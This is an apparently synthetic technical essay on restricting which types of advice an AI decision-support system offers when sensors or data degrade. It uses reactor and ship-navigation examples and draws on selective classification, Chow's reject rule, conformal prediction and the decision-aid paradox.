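# Restricting the kinds of advice an AI decision-support system gives when operating conditions degrade

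## What is restricted, and what stays the same

An AI decision-support system is software that advises a person who then decides what to do. Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators use such systems or are trying them out. The advice can be a report of current readings, a diagnosis, a ranked list of options or an instruction to act. The same system can be reliable for one kind of advice and unreliable for another, and the difference can grow when a sensor fails, data become outdated or a communications link drops. Designers can have the system withhold the kinds of advice that have become unreliable and keep offering the rest. The underlying model does not change, and the person still decides. "Advisory output restriction" is a descriptive label for this arrangement, which has no established name.

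For example, a reactor in a chemical plant produces heat as it runs and depends on a jacket of flowing coolant to stay within its temperature limits. An operator monitors it from a control room with the help of an advisor built on a large language model, which receives sensor values, alarms and written procedures. Normally, the advisor shows readings, names probable faults and proposes specific changes, such as opening the coolant valve from 40 to 55 percent. Then the coolant flow reading falls by half, although the valve has not moved and the pump draws its usual power. Either the flow has dropped or the flow meter has failed. The advisor keeps showing readings, marks the flow as suspect, and prompts the operator to check the meter against a local gauge. It stops proposing changes to the coolant valve, but the operator can still move the valve at any time.

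The figures are illustrative, but the problem comes from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial plants. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in such a reactor and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow measurement. *ADMITBench* therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. When the evidence is degraded, it counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" (pass the matter to someone with more authority) as valid actions.

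Telling the operator to open the valve and withholding that instruction both carry risks. If the meter has failed and the true flow is normal, opening the valve overcools the reactor, which can slow the reaction and let unreacted feed build up. If the flow really has dropped, withholding the instruction deprives the operator of useful advice.

### Types, conditions and the permitted set

A recommendation type is a class of output defined by what the user is meant to do with it. The operator is meant only to notice a temperature reading, but to accept a diagnosis and to carry out an instruction such as "open the valve to 55 percent." The operating condition is the state of the inputs and surroundings that affects how reliable the advice is. At the reactor, it consists of the health of the sensors and the age of the data; elsewhere, it might include visibility or radio interference. A condition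 monitor is a component that estimates the operating condition, and its estimate determines the permitted set, which is the set of recommendation types the system may offer at that moment.

Let *R* be the set of recommendation types and *C* the set of operating conditions. The designer writes a function *P* that assigns a subset *P*(*c*) of *R* to each condition *c* in *C*. The monitor estimates the true condition as *ĉ*, and the interface displays an output of type *r* only if *r* belongs to *P*(*ĉ*). The rule does not involve the model's own computation.

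For the reactor, a small version of *P* could look like this:

| Recommendation type | All sensors trusted | Coolant flow suspect | Flow suspect, temperature data stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, each with its age and a trust flag | Offered | Offered | Offered |
| Request to verify a reading or to escalate | Offered | Offered | Offered |
| Diagnosis of the fault | Offered | Offered, with rival explanations | Withheld |
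| Ranked list of corrective options | Offered | Withheld | Withheld |
| Instruction to lower the feed rate | Offered | Offered | Withheld |
| Instruction to change the coolant valve | Offered | Withheld | Withheld |

The two bottom rows show that the designer has to choose how finely to divide the types of advice. Both are instructions to act, and a coarser table would merge them. But lowering the feed reduces the heat that the reaction can release regardless of what the coolant is doing, and the operator can follow the effect on the temperature reading, so this advice is still sound without the flow meter. A merged row would withhold it along with the unsound advice.

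Dividing advice and operating conditions into finer categories takes more work to justify. Six types of advice and three conditions make eighteen entries, and each is a claim about reliability that someone has to support. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) already calls for simpler boundaries, with an "operational domain" for the whole system and an "operational design domain" for the machine-learning component. Restricting advice by type needs, in effect, a separate domain for each type.

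The rule also depends on *ĉ*, the estimated condition, rather than the true condition. If the monitor misses the failed meter, the valve instruction stays on the screen unchanged, and if it flags a healthy meter, the operator loses good advice. Misra and colleagues give a reason to keep the monitor separate from the language model. They argue that trust in a piece of evidence should be based on its source and provenance, and not at all on a model's description of its own evidence as trustworthy. Their framework does not test the monitor, however, because each scenario comes with sensor-trust flags already attached, and producing those flags may be the hard part at a real plant.

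A program must also be able to tell the types apart, a requirement that is easy to overlook because older control screens meet it automatically. They show the flow reading and the proposed valve setting in separate fields, so blanking one leaves the other untouched. A language model produces running text, and a sentence such as "cooling is failing because the valve is too far closed" is a diagnosis that also implies an instruction. Misra and colleagues convert every response into a structured record with separate fields for the proposed action, the diagnosis, the cited evidence and the verification steps. They want evaluators to report unparseable responses as a separate category, because people cannot reliably govern advice they cannot reliably interpret.

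### How much of the decision the advice pre-empts

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the most common way to sort what automation does for people. It distinguishes four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. Designers can automate each function to a different extent. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they believed that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them.

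The four functions can be used to order kinds of advice by how much they leave the operator to decide. A reading belongs to information acquisition, and the operator must still work out what is happening and what to do about it. A diagnosis belongs to analysis, and an operator who accepts it has only the response left to decide. A ranked list narrows the response to a few options, and an instruction leaves the operator only to accept or refuse. At the implementation stage, the machine carries out the action itself, such as turning a valve, and is no longer giving advice.

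Requests to verify do not fit neatly into this order. "Check the flow meter against the local gauge" is an instruction, but it asks only for information and leaves the decision about the valve open. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach in medicine, where a hospital tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be redesigned. The existing tool issues a risk score and alerts; the proposed redesign would suggest laboratory tests that reduce uncertainty about the patient. Advice to "hold" leaves much less open, though it looks equally modest. Leaving the valve alone while a reactor heats up is a decision about the reactor, and Misra and colleagues include unsafe delay among the consequences they check.

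This order measures how much judgement the advice leaves to the operator, not how reliable the advice is, so it would be a mistake to fill in the table by cutting instructions first, then ranked options, then diagnoses as conditions get worse. In the reactor table, the instruction to lower the feed stays available when the flow meter is suspect. The ranked list of valve options does not, even though it leaves more judgement to the operator, because ranking the options requires a flow figure. Misra and colleagues make a similar point when they allow for "safe containment", in which an incomplete or wrong diagnosis is paired with an appropriate decision to hold, verify or escalate.

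Zhang and colleagues also showed that one system can offer these kinds of advice separately. They built an aid for airline pilots handling diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its planned destination and has to land elsewhere. The aid has four versions, all built around the same map and table of nearby airports. One sorts the airports by the system's evaluation and marks up to three as recommended. Another only highlights potential constraints, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red. A combined version highlights constraints in normal flight and adds recommendations in an emergency, and a baseline version has no AI support.

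The combined version is the closest to a permitted set that changes with circumstances, but it offers more when something goes wrong, while the reactor's offers less. The two designs need not conflict, because an emergency can happen without degraded inputs. For example, a flight with a sick passenger may have perfect data on every airport in range.

### Neighbouring measures

An advisory output restriction does not change model capability or decision authority. Model capability is what the underlying model can compute, whether or not anyone sees the result. Decision authority is the right to choose and carry out an action, as distinct from advising on it. These two terms help distinguish the restriction from five other measures that look similar from the control room but work differently.

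| Measure at the reactor | Model | Output | Decision authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory output restriction | Unchanged | Some types disappear, others remain | Stays with the operator |
| Switch to a simpler model | Replaced | Every type can remain, with different content | Stays with the operator |
| Hand the action to the machine | Unchanged or replaced | Valve advice becomes a valve command | Passes to the machine, wholly or partly |
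| Abstain on single cases | Unchanged | No answer on this case | Stays with the operator |
| Shut the advisor off | Unchanged but idle | Nothing | Stays with the operator |
| Limit the operator's choices | Unchanged | Need not change | Stays with the operator, over fewer options |

Control engineers have long kept simpler mechanisms in reserve. Misra and colleagues cite the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or transfer control to a verified fallback. Applied to advice, this principle would mean replacing the language model with, for example, a fixed rule that relates reactor temperature to valve position, so the operator would still receive valve instructions. If a sound rule exists that does not need the flow meter, using it may well serve the operator better than withholding the instruction. Replacing the model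 is harder to distinguish from restricting its advice when the reserve model can produce only readings and alarms, because the screen looks the same in both cases.

Of these measures, regulators have classified handing the action to the machine most carefully. In EASA's 2024 guidance, the end user of a Level 1 system takes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions automatically under the user's full oversight, and a Level 3 system has full authority to decide and act. The proposed next issue, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, covers Level 3 operations where the human may be remote or absent. Endsley and Kiris described comparable levels in 1995. According to a summary by the American research organisation MITRE, a "decision support" system makes suggestions while the human decides and acts, and a "monitored AI" system decides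 and acts while the human can only veto.

Such scales classify systems by who decides, so restricting advice hardly changes a system's level. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, puts support for information acquisition, analysis and decision-making together in Level 1, so every row of the reactor table falls within one level. The 2024 guidance divides Level 1 into 1A, "human augmentation", and 1B, cognitive assistance in choosing decisions and actions. Under that division, the reactor's advisor works at 1B in good conditions and moves towards 1A when the flow meter becomes suspect.

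An operator can also have formal authority over a decision without controlling it. If the operator carries out every valve instruction within seconds, the machine is making the decision in practice, and withholding the instruction returns that decision to the operator. Misra and colleagues use "authority" in a different sense. When they write that it may narrow on degraded evidence, they mean what the advisor may propose, which depends on how much the plant has delegated to it. This is close to a permitted set, and the operator's decision authority does not shrink with it. Official rules on lost communications have to settle whether to change what the advisor may propose or what the operator may decide.

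Abstention means giving no answer on a particular case because the expected error is too high. An abstaining advisor might give no valve setting at 9:00 and a confident one at 9:10, with the same suspect meter throughout. A restriction removes valve instructions for as long as the condition lasts, even when the model would have been right. But the operator can learn beforehand what the advisor will not offer, and the rule does not have to rely on the model's own estimate of its error. This is an advantage because, as Zhang and colleagues note, well-calibrated confidence scores are hard to achieve and models can be wrong with high confidence. The difference between restriction and abstention depends partly on how finely conditions are divided. If an engineer keeps subdividing them (flow suspect and temperature rising, then flow suspect and temperature rising fast with a full reactor), each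 condition eventually covers a single case, and the restriction becomes abstention.

Shutting the advisor off is the extreme case of restriction, in which no advice is permitted. At the reactor, it would also remove the prompt to check the meter, which is arguably the most useful thing on the screen at that moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates restriction from shutdown in an example from air traffic control. When the risk looks high, one of the controller's options is to temporarily disable specific AI functions for some situations and go back to manual procedures, while supervisors decide whether the whole system is on. The controller there fills the role of the condition monitor, which adds human judgement about local circumstances but uses up attention on a busy shift. Restriction differs little from shutdown when the remaining advice is of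 little use, for example if the reactor's advisor shows only readings that the operator already has on another panel.

An interlock that physically blocks the coolant valve beyond a set limit also differs from the restriction, because it removes an option from the operator rather than just a suggestion. This is the least secure of the five distinctions, since withholding a suggestion can still influence the operator's choice. An operator under time pressure who sees a prompt to verify and a proposal to lower the feed may never consider the coolant valve, or may infer that the system has ruled it out. The remaining advice can also reveal what was withheld. For example, "probable loss of cooling" points to the valve almost as clearly as an instruction would. In the pilots' aid, a table with two of three airports highlighted in red comes close to recommending the third.

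Some designers use this effect deliberately. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that shows pathologists which image regions might contain a tumour, but not how the model classified them. Its designers tuned the threshold to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who found nothing in the suggested regions could be relatively sure that the rest of the image was clear, even without seeing the model's classifications.

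At the reactor, where operators should not take missing advice to mean that the valve is fine, a notice such as "no valve advice, flow meter suspect" is harder to misread that way than a blank space. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a similar requirement, called "decision aid limitation". The aid must alert the operator when missing data or its own design prevents it from helping, so that the operator can supply the data or promptly try something else.

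### Several names, and mostly older machines

That requirement is one of several measures, known by different names, that cover part of the idea. Others are disabling a function, narrowing the system's authority and, in aircraft warning systems, the inhibit, a rule that blocks a named alert or advisory under a stated condition. None matches the idea exactly. For example, a duty to notify the operator of a limit does not require the aid to withhold anything. The evidence is spread across fields that do not cite one another much, and anyone collecting it has to judge how closely each source matches the idea.

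Much of that evidence comes from systems that do not use machine learning. Inhibits are fixed rules, and the pilots' aid, which its designers present as AI, evaluates airports against pre-defined criteria that pilots can edit, such as the fuel left on arrival. Findings about how people respond to a missing recommendation probably apply to machine-learning systems too, since a pilot or an operator reacts to a display and seldom knows what kind of program produces it.

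Findings about when to withhold advice apply less well to systems that learn from data. An engineer can see which sensors a fixed rule needs and work out which failures would spoil its output. EASA points out that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully and may be sensitive to changes in operating context or data quality. An engineer can't tell from a language model's design whether a bad flow meter spoils its valve instructions but leaves its diagnoses usable, so someone has to test each entry in the table.

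## Theory: when withholding one kind of advice improves decisions

Testing an entry in the reactor's table means comparing how often the advice is right with how often the operator would be right without it under the same operating condition.

### Comparing the advice with the unaided user

Suppose that under the current condition, advice of type *k* is right with probability *a*, and the user working alone is right with probability *h*. When the system offers the advice, the user follows it with probability *r*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise decides as if it had never appeared. The user then decides correctly with probability

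*r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*h*

Without the advice, the probability is *h*. Offering the advice changes it by *r*(*a* − *h*), so the advice helps only if *a* is greater than *h*. *r* affects the size of the change but not its direction.

A simpler rule that withholds any advice less than, for example, 70% accurate can make decisions worse, because it ignores *h*. *h* also falls when conditions worsen, since the user often relies on the same instruments as the machine. Suppose advice is 55% accurate after a sensor fails, and the user follows 80% of it. If the user would be right 65% of the time alone, the system should withhold the advice. But if the failure means the user would be right only 40% of the time alone, the same advice raises accuracy to 52%. If the advice is instead 80% accurate and the user would be right 85% of the time alone, following 80% of it lowers accuracy to 81%. A 70% threshold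 would wrongly withhold the advice in the second case and wrongly give it in the third.

Developers routinely measure *a* by running a model on recorded data. Measuring *h* is harder, because people have to work without the advice under the same fault, probably in a simulator. Those people also have to know that the system is withholding advice, since a user who thinks no advice means no problem will do worse than *h*.

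Some mistakes also do more damage than others. Let *A* be the average loss from a mistake that the user makes by following wrong advice, and *H* the average loss from a mistake that the user makes alone. Offering the advice reduces the expected loss only if (1 − *a*)·*A* is smaller than (1 − *h*)·*H*. If *A* is much larger than *H*, advice can be right more often than the user and still not be worth offering. For example, an unsure reactor operator might lower the feed slightly and wait, which wastes some production if the worry was unfounded, while a wrong instruction to change the coolant valve could ruin the batch.

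### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A ship's navigator has an advisor that gives two types of advice. A diagnosis identifies the vessel that poses a collision risk, and a manoeuvre is a specific change of course or speed. Heavy rain sometimes clutters the radar. The navigator follows 80% of the advice regardless of conditions.

| Advice and condition | Advice right (*a*) | Navigator alone (*h*) | Navigator with advice | Better choice |
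|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, cluttered radar | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.764 | Offer |
| Manoeuvre, cluttered radar | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | Withhold |
| Manoeuvre, clear radar | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | Offer |

In clutter, the system should give diagnoses but withhold advice on manoeuvres. Switching off the whole advisor would lose the 6.4 percentage points that the diagnosis adds. The advisor gets 22% of its diagnoses wrong and the navigator 30%, so the system should withhold diagnoses too if a mistake by the advisor does more than about 1.36 times as much harm as one of the navigator's own.

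The table is for a system that always identifies radar clutter correctly. If clutter instead occurs 10% of the time and the condition monitor detects 75% of it, withholding the manoeuvre raises accuracy by 8 points in 7.5% of all periods, an average gain of 0.6 points. A false restriction in clear weather lowers accuracy by 12 points, from 87% to 75%. If the monitor imposes one in a fraction *f* of normal periods, the average loss is 0.9 × 12 × *f*, or 10.8*f* points. The restriction therefore improves average accuracy only if *f* is below 0.6 / 10.8, or about 5.6%.

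More generally, let *p* be the share of time that conditions are degraded and *d* the share of that time that the monitor detects. Restriction pays if

*f* < *d* · [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [(*h* − *a*) when degraded / (*a* − *h*) when normal]

The rate at which the navigator follows advice cancels out if it is the same in both conditions. The limit on false restrictions depends heavily on how often clutter occurs. If clutter occurred only 2% of the time, the limit would be about 1%. If mistakes in clutter were three times as harmful as mistakes in clear weather, the limit in the original example would rise to about 17%.

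Even a perfect monitor would raise the navigator's average accuracy on manoeuvres only from 84% to 84.8%, although accuracy in clutter would rise from 57% to 65%. An evaluation that reports only the overall average could easily fail to show the improvement in clutter.

### The decision-aid paradox

The argument so far assumes that a user who rejects advice loses nothing by having considered it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) drop that assumption in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* and describe a paradox in which a user and an aid together are less accurate than either alone. They discuss the expert systems and decision aids of the 1980s, but their reasoning depends only on probabilities. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. Knowing that the aid makes mistakes, the user accepts only half of its advice. After rejecting a recommendation,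 the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy of user and aid is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The drop to 40% produces this result. If the user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, the combined accuracy would be 65%, as the simple rule predicts. Writing *h*′ for the user's accuracy after a rejection, offering advice helps only if

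*a* > *h* + [(1 − *r*) / *r*]·(*h* − *h*′)

In the example, the aid would have to be right more than 80% of the time. Lehner and colleagues assume the 40% figure rather than measuring it, and it probably suits urgent decisions better than slow ones. They concede that studying an aid's reasoning might help a user who then rejects its conclusion, but they point out that a system can present a partial analysis without recommending anything. An advisory output restriction does the same when it keeps diagnoses and drops instructions.

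Discretion works better when the user can tell good advice from bad. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy in the example rises to 66%, though accepting all advice would still give 70%. Lehner and colleagues also describe a user who correctly predicts 70% of the time whether they will succeed on their own. This user consults the aid only when expecting to fail, and is right 74% of the time overall.

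The offer-or-withhold rule can include this skill. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the user follows right advice and *r*₂ the chance that the user follows wrong advice. If rejecting advice costs nothing and the user's errors are independent of the aid's, offering the advice pays when

[*a* / (1 − *a*)]·(*r*₁ / *r*₂) > *h* / (1 − *h*)

On the ship, the manoeuvre advice would be worth offering even in clutter if the navigator followed 80% of the right recommendations and fewer than 53% of the wrong ones.

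The user's and the aid's errors are unlikely to be independent when instruments fail, because the same cluttered radar can mislead both. Lehner and colleagues work out a case in which the user is right only on problems that the aid also gets right, and find a combined accuracy of 67%. They call the effect of this dependence small, but their comparison is faulty because the two cases make different assumptions about the user. The independent case, which they put at 68% but which should be 66% by their own equation, assumes the user is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice. The dependent case assumes the user is right 60% of the time overall. With 60% in both cases, independent errors give 74% and shared errors give 67%, so the same skill at spotting bad advice improves accuracy about half as much when the user and the aid fail together.

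Lehner and colleagues' analysis gives some support for letting the system filter the advice. They suggest building "metarules" into the aid that identify situations in which the user should probably ignore it, such as when much of the data is missing. A condition monitor does the same job. However, their metarules would flag the advice, not remove it, and their other proposals, teaching people how the aid works and making them aware of their own biases, leave the judgement to the user. Their analysis implies that the judgement should go to whoever is better at recognising when the advice is wrong. For a dead sensor or old data, that is often the machine, which can check faster than a person under time pressure. For circumstances that no sensor records, such as a technician working on the flow meter that morning, it may well be the person.

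Filtering also doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy that occurs when users choose which advice to accept. Suppose conditions are good 80% of the time, and the aid that is right 70% of the time overall is right 80% of the time in good conditions and 30% in bad ones. Without the aid, the user is right 60% of the time. If the system withholds advice in bad conditions and the user accepts all the rest, the user is right 76% of the time. If the user accepts only half of the remaining advice, and is right 40% of the time when rejecting it, overall accuracy falls to 60%, the same as without the aid.

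### Withholding advice changes how people treat the rest

How often people follow advice may depend on how often they receive it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant first made an unaided estimate. In one group, a trained policy then showed an algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the participant's. This policy compares *a* with *h* case by case.

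On a score where 1 is perfect, participants who received this selective advice averaged 0.781. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate averaged 0.770, those who saw it at random times 0.755, and those who never saw it 0.719. Random withholding did worse than constant advice, so advising less often did not help by itself. An ideal policy based on knowing the true outcomes in advance scored 0.825, so better selection could have raised scores further.

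When their own estimates differed from the algorithm's, participants with selective advice adopted its exact figure 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who saw advice every time. Noti and Chen caution that other differences between the groups could explain this gap. But within the group that received advice at random, people who happened to see less advice accepted a larger share of it. If restricting advice by type has the same effect, *r* will rise for the advice that remains. Good advice will then be more useful, but bad advice will do more harm when the monitor misses a fault.

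Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Compared with constant advice, it cut the share of harmless defendants whom participants rated high-risk from 38.0% to 22.9%, but raised the share of risky defendants whom they rated low-risk from 41.8% to 51.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The participants were lay people doing a simulated task in which no inputs failed, so the experiment supports informed withholding in general but did not test restricting advice under degraded conditions.

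### Rejecting single cases: Chow's rule

In pattern recognition, a classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimal rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in general form. For each input, the classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, and declines to answer if that loss exceeds the loss from declining. If every error has a loss of 1 and declining always has a loss of *c*, the classifier answers only when its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − *c*.

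In decision support, a rejected case goes to the user, who gets it wrong with probability 1 − *h*. Setting the rejection cost *c* to 1 − *h* makes Chow's threshold *h*. The offer-or-withhold rule is therefore Chow's rule applied to the average accuracy of a type of advice instead of to single cases. A formulation in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost vary between inputs, which would allow *h* to change with the operating condition.

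Chow's rule minimises expected cost if the classifier knows the exact probability that each answer is right. Under that assumption, rejecting single cases is always at least as good as withholding a whole type of advice. Suppose that in clutter the ship's advisor is 80% accurate on half of its manoeuvres and 30% accurate on the other half, and that its confidence scores distinguish the two halves. If it offers only the better half, the navigator is right 71% of the time, compared with 65% if it withholds all manoeuvres. But clutter may also make the confidence scores unreliable, so that the high-confidence half is only 55% accurate, like the rest. Offering that half then gives the navigator only 61% accuracy, so withholding the whole type is better. The case for restricting advice by type therefore depends on how reliable the model's confidence in single cases is under the degraded condition.

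Chow's rule is open to doubt even in normal conditions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that exact knowledge of these probabilities is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposed a separate threshold for each class of data and reported advantages for this approach on remote-sensing images from several sensors. Those classes are categories of input, not of output as recommendation types are, but a single threshold will still be wrong for at least one type of recommendation if a model overstates its confidence more for manoeuvres than for diagnoses.

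### Selective classification: coverage against risk

Chow's rule requires the designer to specify how bad a rejection is compared with an error, which can be hard when, for example, an error injures someone and a rejection only takes up time. Selective classification avoids this comparison by using two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss, or simply its error rate, on those inputs. A designer can set a maximum risk and look for the greatest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk.

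Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's. The system answers inputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off and, where needed, chooses at random whether to answer those exactly on it. The optimality result again assumes that the designer knows the true distribution of inputs and right answers.

Selective risk leaves out what happens to rejected inputs. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the model could answer regardless of confidence, it covered 98.7% of the questions with an error rate of 23.6%. Accepting only answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.71 cut the error rate to 9.4% and coverage to 63.7%.

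Ortiz's counts imply that the threshold removed 105 answers, about half of which were right. If a person then answered those questions, removing the system's answers would improve the result only if the person got more than half of them right, and the questions may well be hard for people too. Someone evaluating a selective system for decision support therefore needs *h* for the withheld cases, not for all cases.

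### A coarser answer in place of none

An advisor may have low confidence in a specific answer but high confidence in a more general one. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a model assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. An ordinary selective classifier with a confidence threshold above 0.33 gives no answer, while a hierarchical one reports a malignant tumour with 99% confidence, which is enough for doctors to act on.

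The method needs a tree of categories in which each general category contains the specific ones below it. The system starts from the most probable specific answer. If its probability is below the threshold, the system moves up to the next general category, whose probability is the sum of those beneath it, and repeats this until the probability reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because any category that contains a right answer is also right, but it can make the answer less informative. Goren and colleagues measure how informative an answer is by redefining coverage as 1 − log(*m*) / log(*M*), where *m* is the number of specific answers in the chosen category and *M* is the total number. With 1,000 possible answers, a category that contains 10 of them has a coverage of two-thirds, and the category that contains all of them has a coverage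 of zero.

On 1,115 image classifiers, this procedure reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures error across all levels of coverage, by an average of almost 15% compared with all-or-nothing rejection. Goren and colleagues also provide a way to choose the threshold so that, with a chosen level of confidence, accuracy on new cases falls within a stated margin of a target. This guarantee assumes that the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled cases used to set the threshold, meaning that the order of the combined cases carries no information. The assumption holds if all the cases are drawn at random from the same source.

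The idea applies to the level of detail within one type of advice. "Turn to starboard" is a more general version of "turn 30 degrees to starboard", so an advisor that can't estimate distance could drop the angle. The idea does not justify falling back from a manoeuvre to a diagnosis, because a diagnosis is not a more general version of a manoeuvre. An advisor canecommend the right manoeuvre while its diagnosis is wrong, as Misra and colleagues allow in their "safe containment" cases, so giving the diagnosis instead can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

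Advice should not always become coarser when sensors get worse, either. In *Finite Reliability Representations*, Yoon and Kim (2026) study how finely a controller needs to distinguish between possible states of the world. They prove that adding independent noise to a sensor can never make two beliefs about the world easier to tell apart using the sensor's next reading. But they warn that good decisions may require more distinctions as sensing gets worse. For example, if a blurred echo could come from either of two ships that require opposite turns, the advice "change course" does not help the navigator, who needs to know about both possibilities.

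### Separate calibration for each type of advice

Conformal prediction also gives a less specific answer under uncertainty, but it offers a set of candidates and needs no tree. An engineer first collects labelled calibration cases and scores how poorly the right answer fits the model's output in each one. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the engineer takes the 90th smallest score as a limit. In a new case, the system lists every answer whose score is within that limit. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the list has at least a 90% chance of containing that answer. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer.

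The 90% is an average over all cases and can hide a weak type of advice. Suppose diagnoses make up 80% of an advisor's output and their lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. If manoeuvres make up the rest, their lists could succeed only 70% of the time without bringing the average below 90%. Calibrating each group separately addresses this. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions "Mondrian" variants of conformal prediction, which provide a guarantee for each group. For an advisory output restriction, each group would be one recommendation type under one operating condition, and the guarantee would require exchangeability only within the group.

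The drawback is the amount of data required. To show with 90% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, an engineer needs at least 45 independent test cases with no errors. A table with six types of advice and three conditions would require 810 cases, and 540 of them would have to come from the two degraded conditions, which may seldom occur at a plant. Simulated faults could supply the missing cases, but the guarantee would hold only for real faults that resemble the simulated ones. Someone also has to label the right answer for each case, which is harder for a manoeuvre than for a diagnosis because nobody observes what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

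Conformal prediction's guarantee is also limited. It is an average over all cases, so a system whose list has a 90% chance of containing the right answer may be less than 90% accurate when the list has only one entry. The guarantee also does not depend on how accurate the user is without advice. Advice that meets a 90% target still lowers the accuracy of a user who would be right 95% of the time alone.

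### Guarantees when conditions change

A changed operating condition can break each of these guarantees. If an engineer calibrates an advisor with a working flow meter and the meter then sticks at half its true value, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The model may assign high confidence to a loss of cooling because, during calibration, a low reading almost always meant one. The limit that admitted 90% of correct answers might now admit 60%, and the calculation would not reveal the drop. Chow's rule also fails because its probabilities describe a plant with a working meter. A hierarchical classifier would sum these faulty probabilities and might confidently report "cooling fault" when the fault is in the meter.

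*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes in the data, without assumptions about their distribution, requires either structural assumptions or a system that can decline to act in some cases. Declining cases can therefore make such a guarantee possible without structural assumptions, but the system still has to decline the right ones.

Choosing which cases to reject becomes harder as the data change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports tests on artificial data and on a cancer-detection task with images from a different hospital system. As the data changed more, the classifiers fell further behind an ideal one that rejects exactly the right cases, and they became confidently wrong.

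Saeed and colleagues tried to guarantee a limit on the error rate separately for each operating regime. They used small open language models that choose from a fixed list, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. For each known regime, they tested thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled data and stopped when they could no longer show that the error rate among answered cases was below the target. Within that regime, the error rate stays below the target with at least 90% probability, again assuming exchangeability. Inputs that match no known regime get a more cautious threshold. They state that no such guarantee is possible for changes the system has not seen, so they counted failures instead.

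They ran 27 tests on changed data, with three training runs for each of nine kinds of change, and aimed for an error rate of at most 10%.

| Rule for answering | Tests above 10% error, smaller model | Tests above 10% error, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each regime | 4 | 6 |
| One threshold on a trained risk score | 5 | 3 |
| One threshold on the model's highest probability | 15 | 5 |
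| Conformal list with a single entry | 14 | 9 |

The choice of score mattered more than the separate thresholds. Sorting inputs into regimes had little effect, partly because the cautious threshold was often no stricter than the normal one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced the failures to 3 and 2, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and want a further test to confirm it. With a 5% target, the system with regime thresholds never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered almost nothing.

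In a separate test, the researchers removed the right option from the list, and the system still chose a wrong answer about 60% of the time. An advisor that chooses from a fixed menu of manoeuvres could fail in the same way when none of them is safe. These experiments involved text classification, not failing sensors, so their results are a reason for caution about the methods, not an estimate of error rates at a plant.

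Ortiz's video test comes closer to a loss of sensor data. He cut the frames given to the model from between 15 and 18 per video to 6. The model's median reported confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence does not track the available evidence, but his figures support a milder conclusion. The error rate over all answers rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames often did not matter. Average reported confidence fell by 2.8 points, not far short of the 3.8-point fall in accuracy. At the threshold of 0.71, the error rate stayed at about 9% while coverage fell to 53.7%.

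A second measure of confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, shows more clearly that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls. When the model was given six frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy on this version of the test fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. A threshold on that probability would have withheld few of the additional mistakes.

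An advisory output restriction does not depend on confidence scores for individual cases. *Learning When to Stop* describes a theoretical counterpart called testable distribution shift, in which a system may reject all the new data instead of choosing which cases to reject. The system then doesn't need to rank cases by confidence, but it must still detect that the data have changed, and a false alarm makes it withhold every good answer it would have given.

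## Published designs and technical tests

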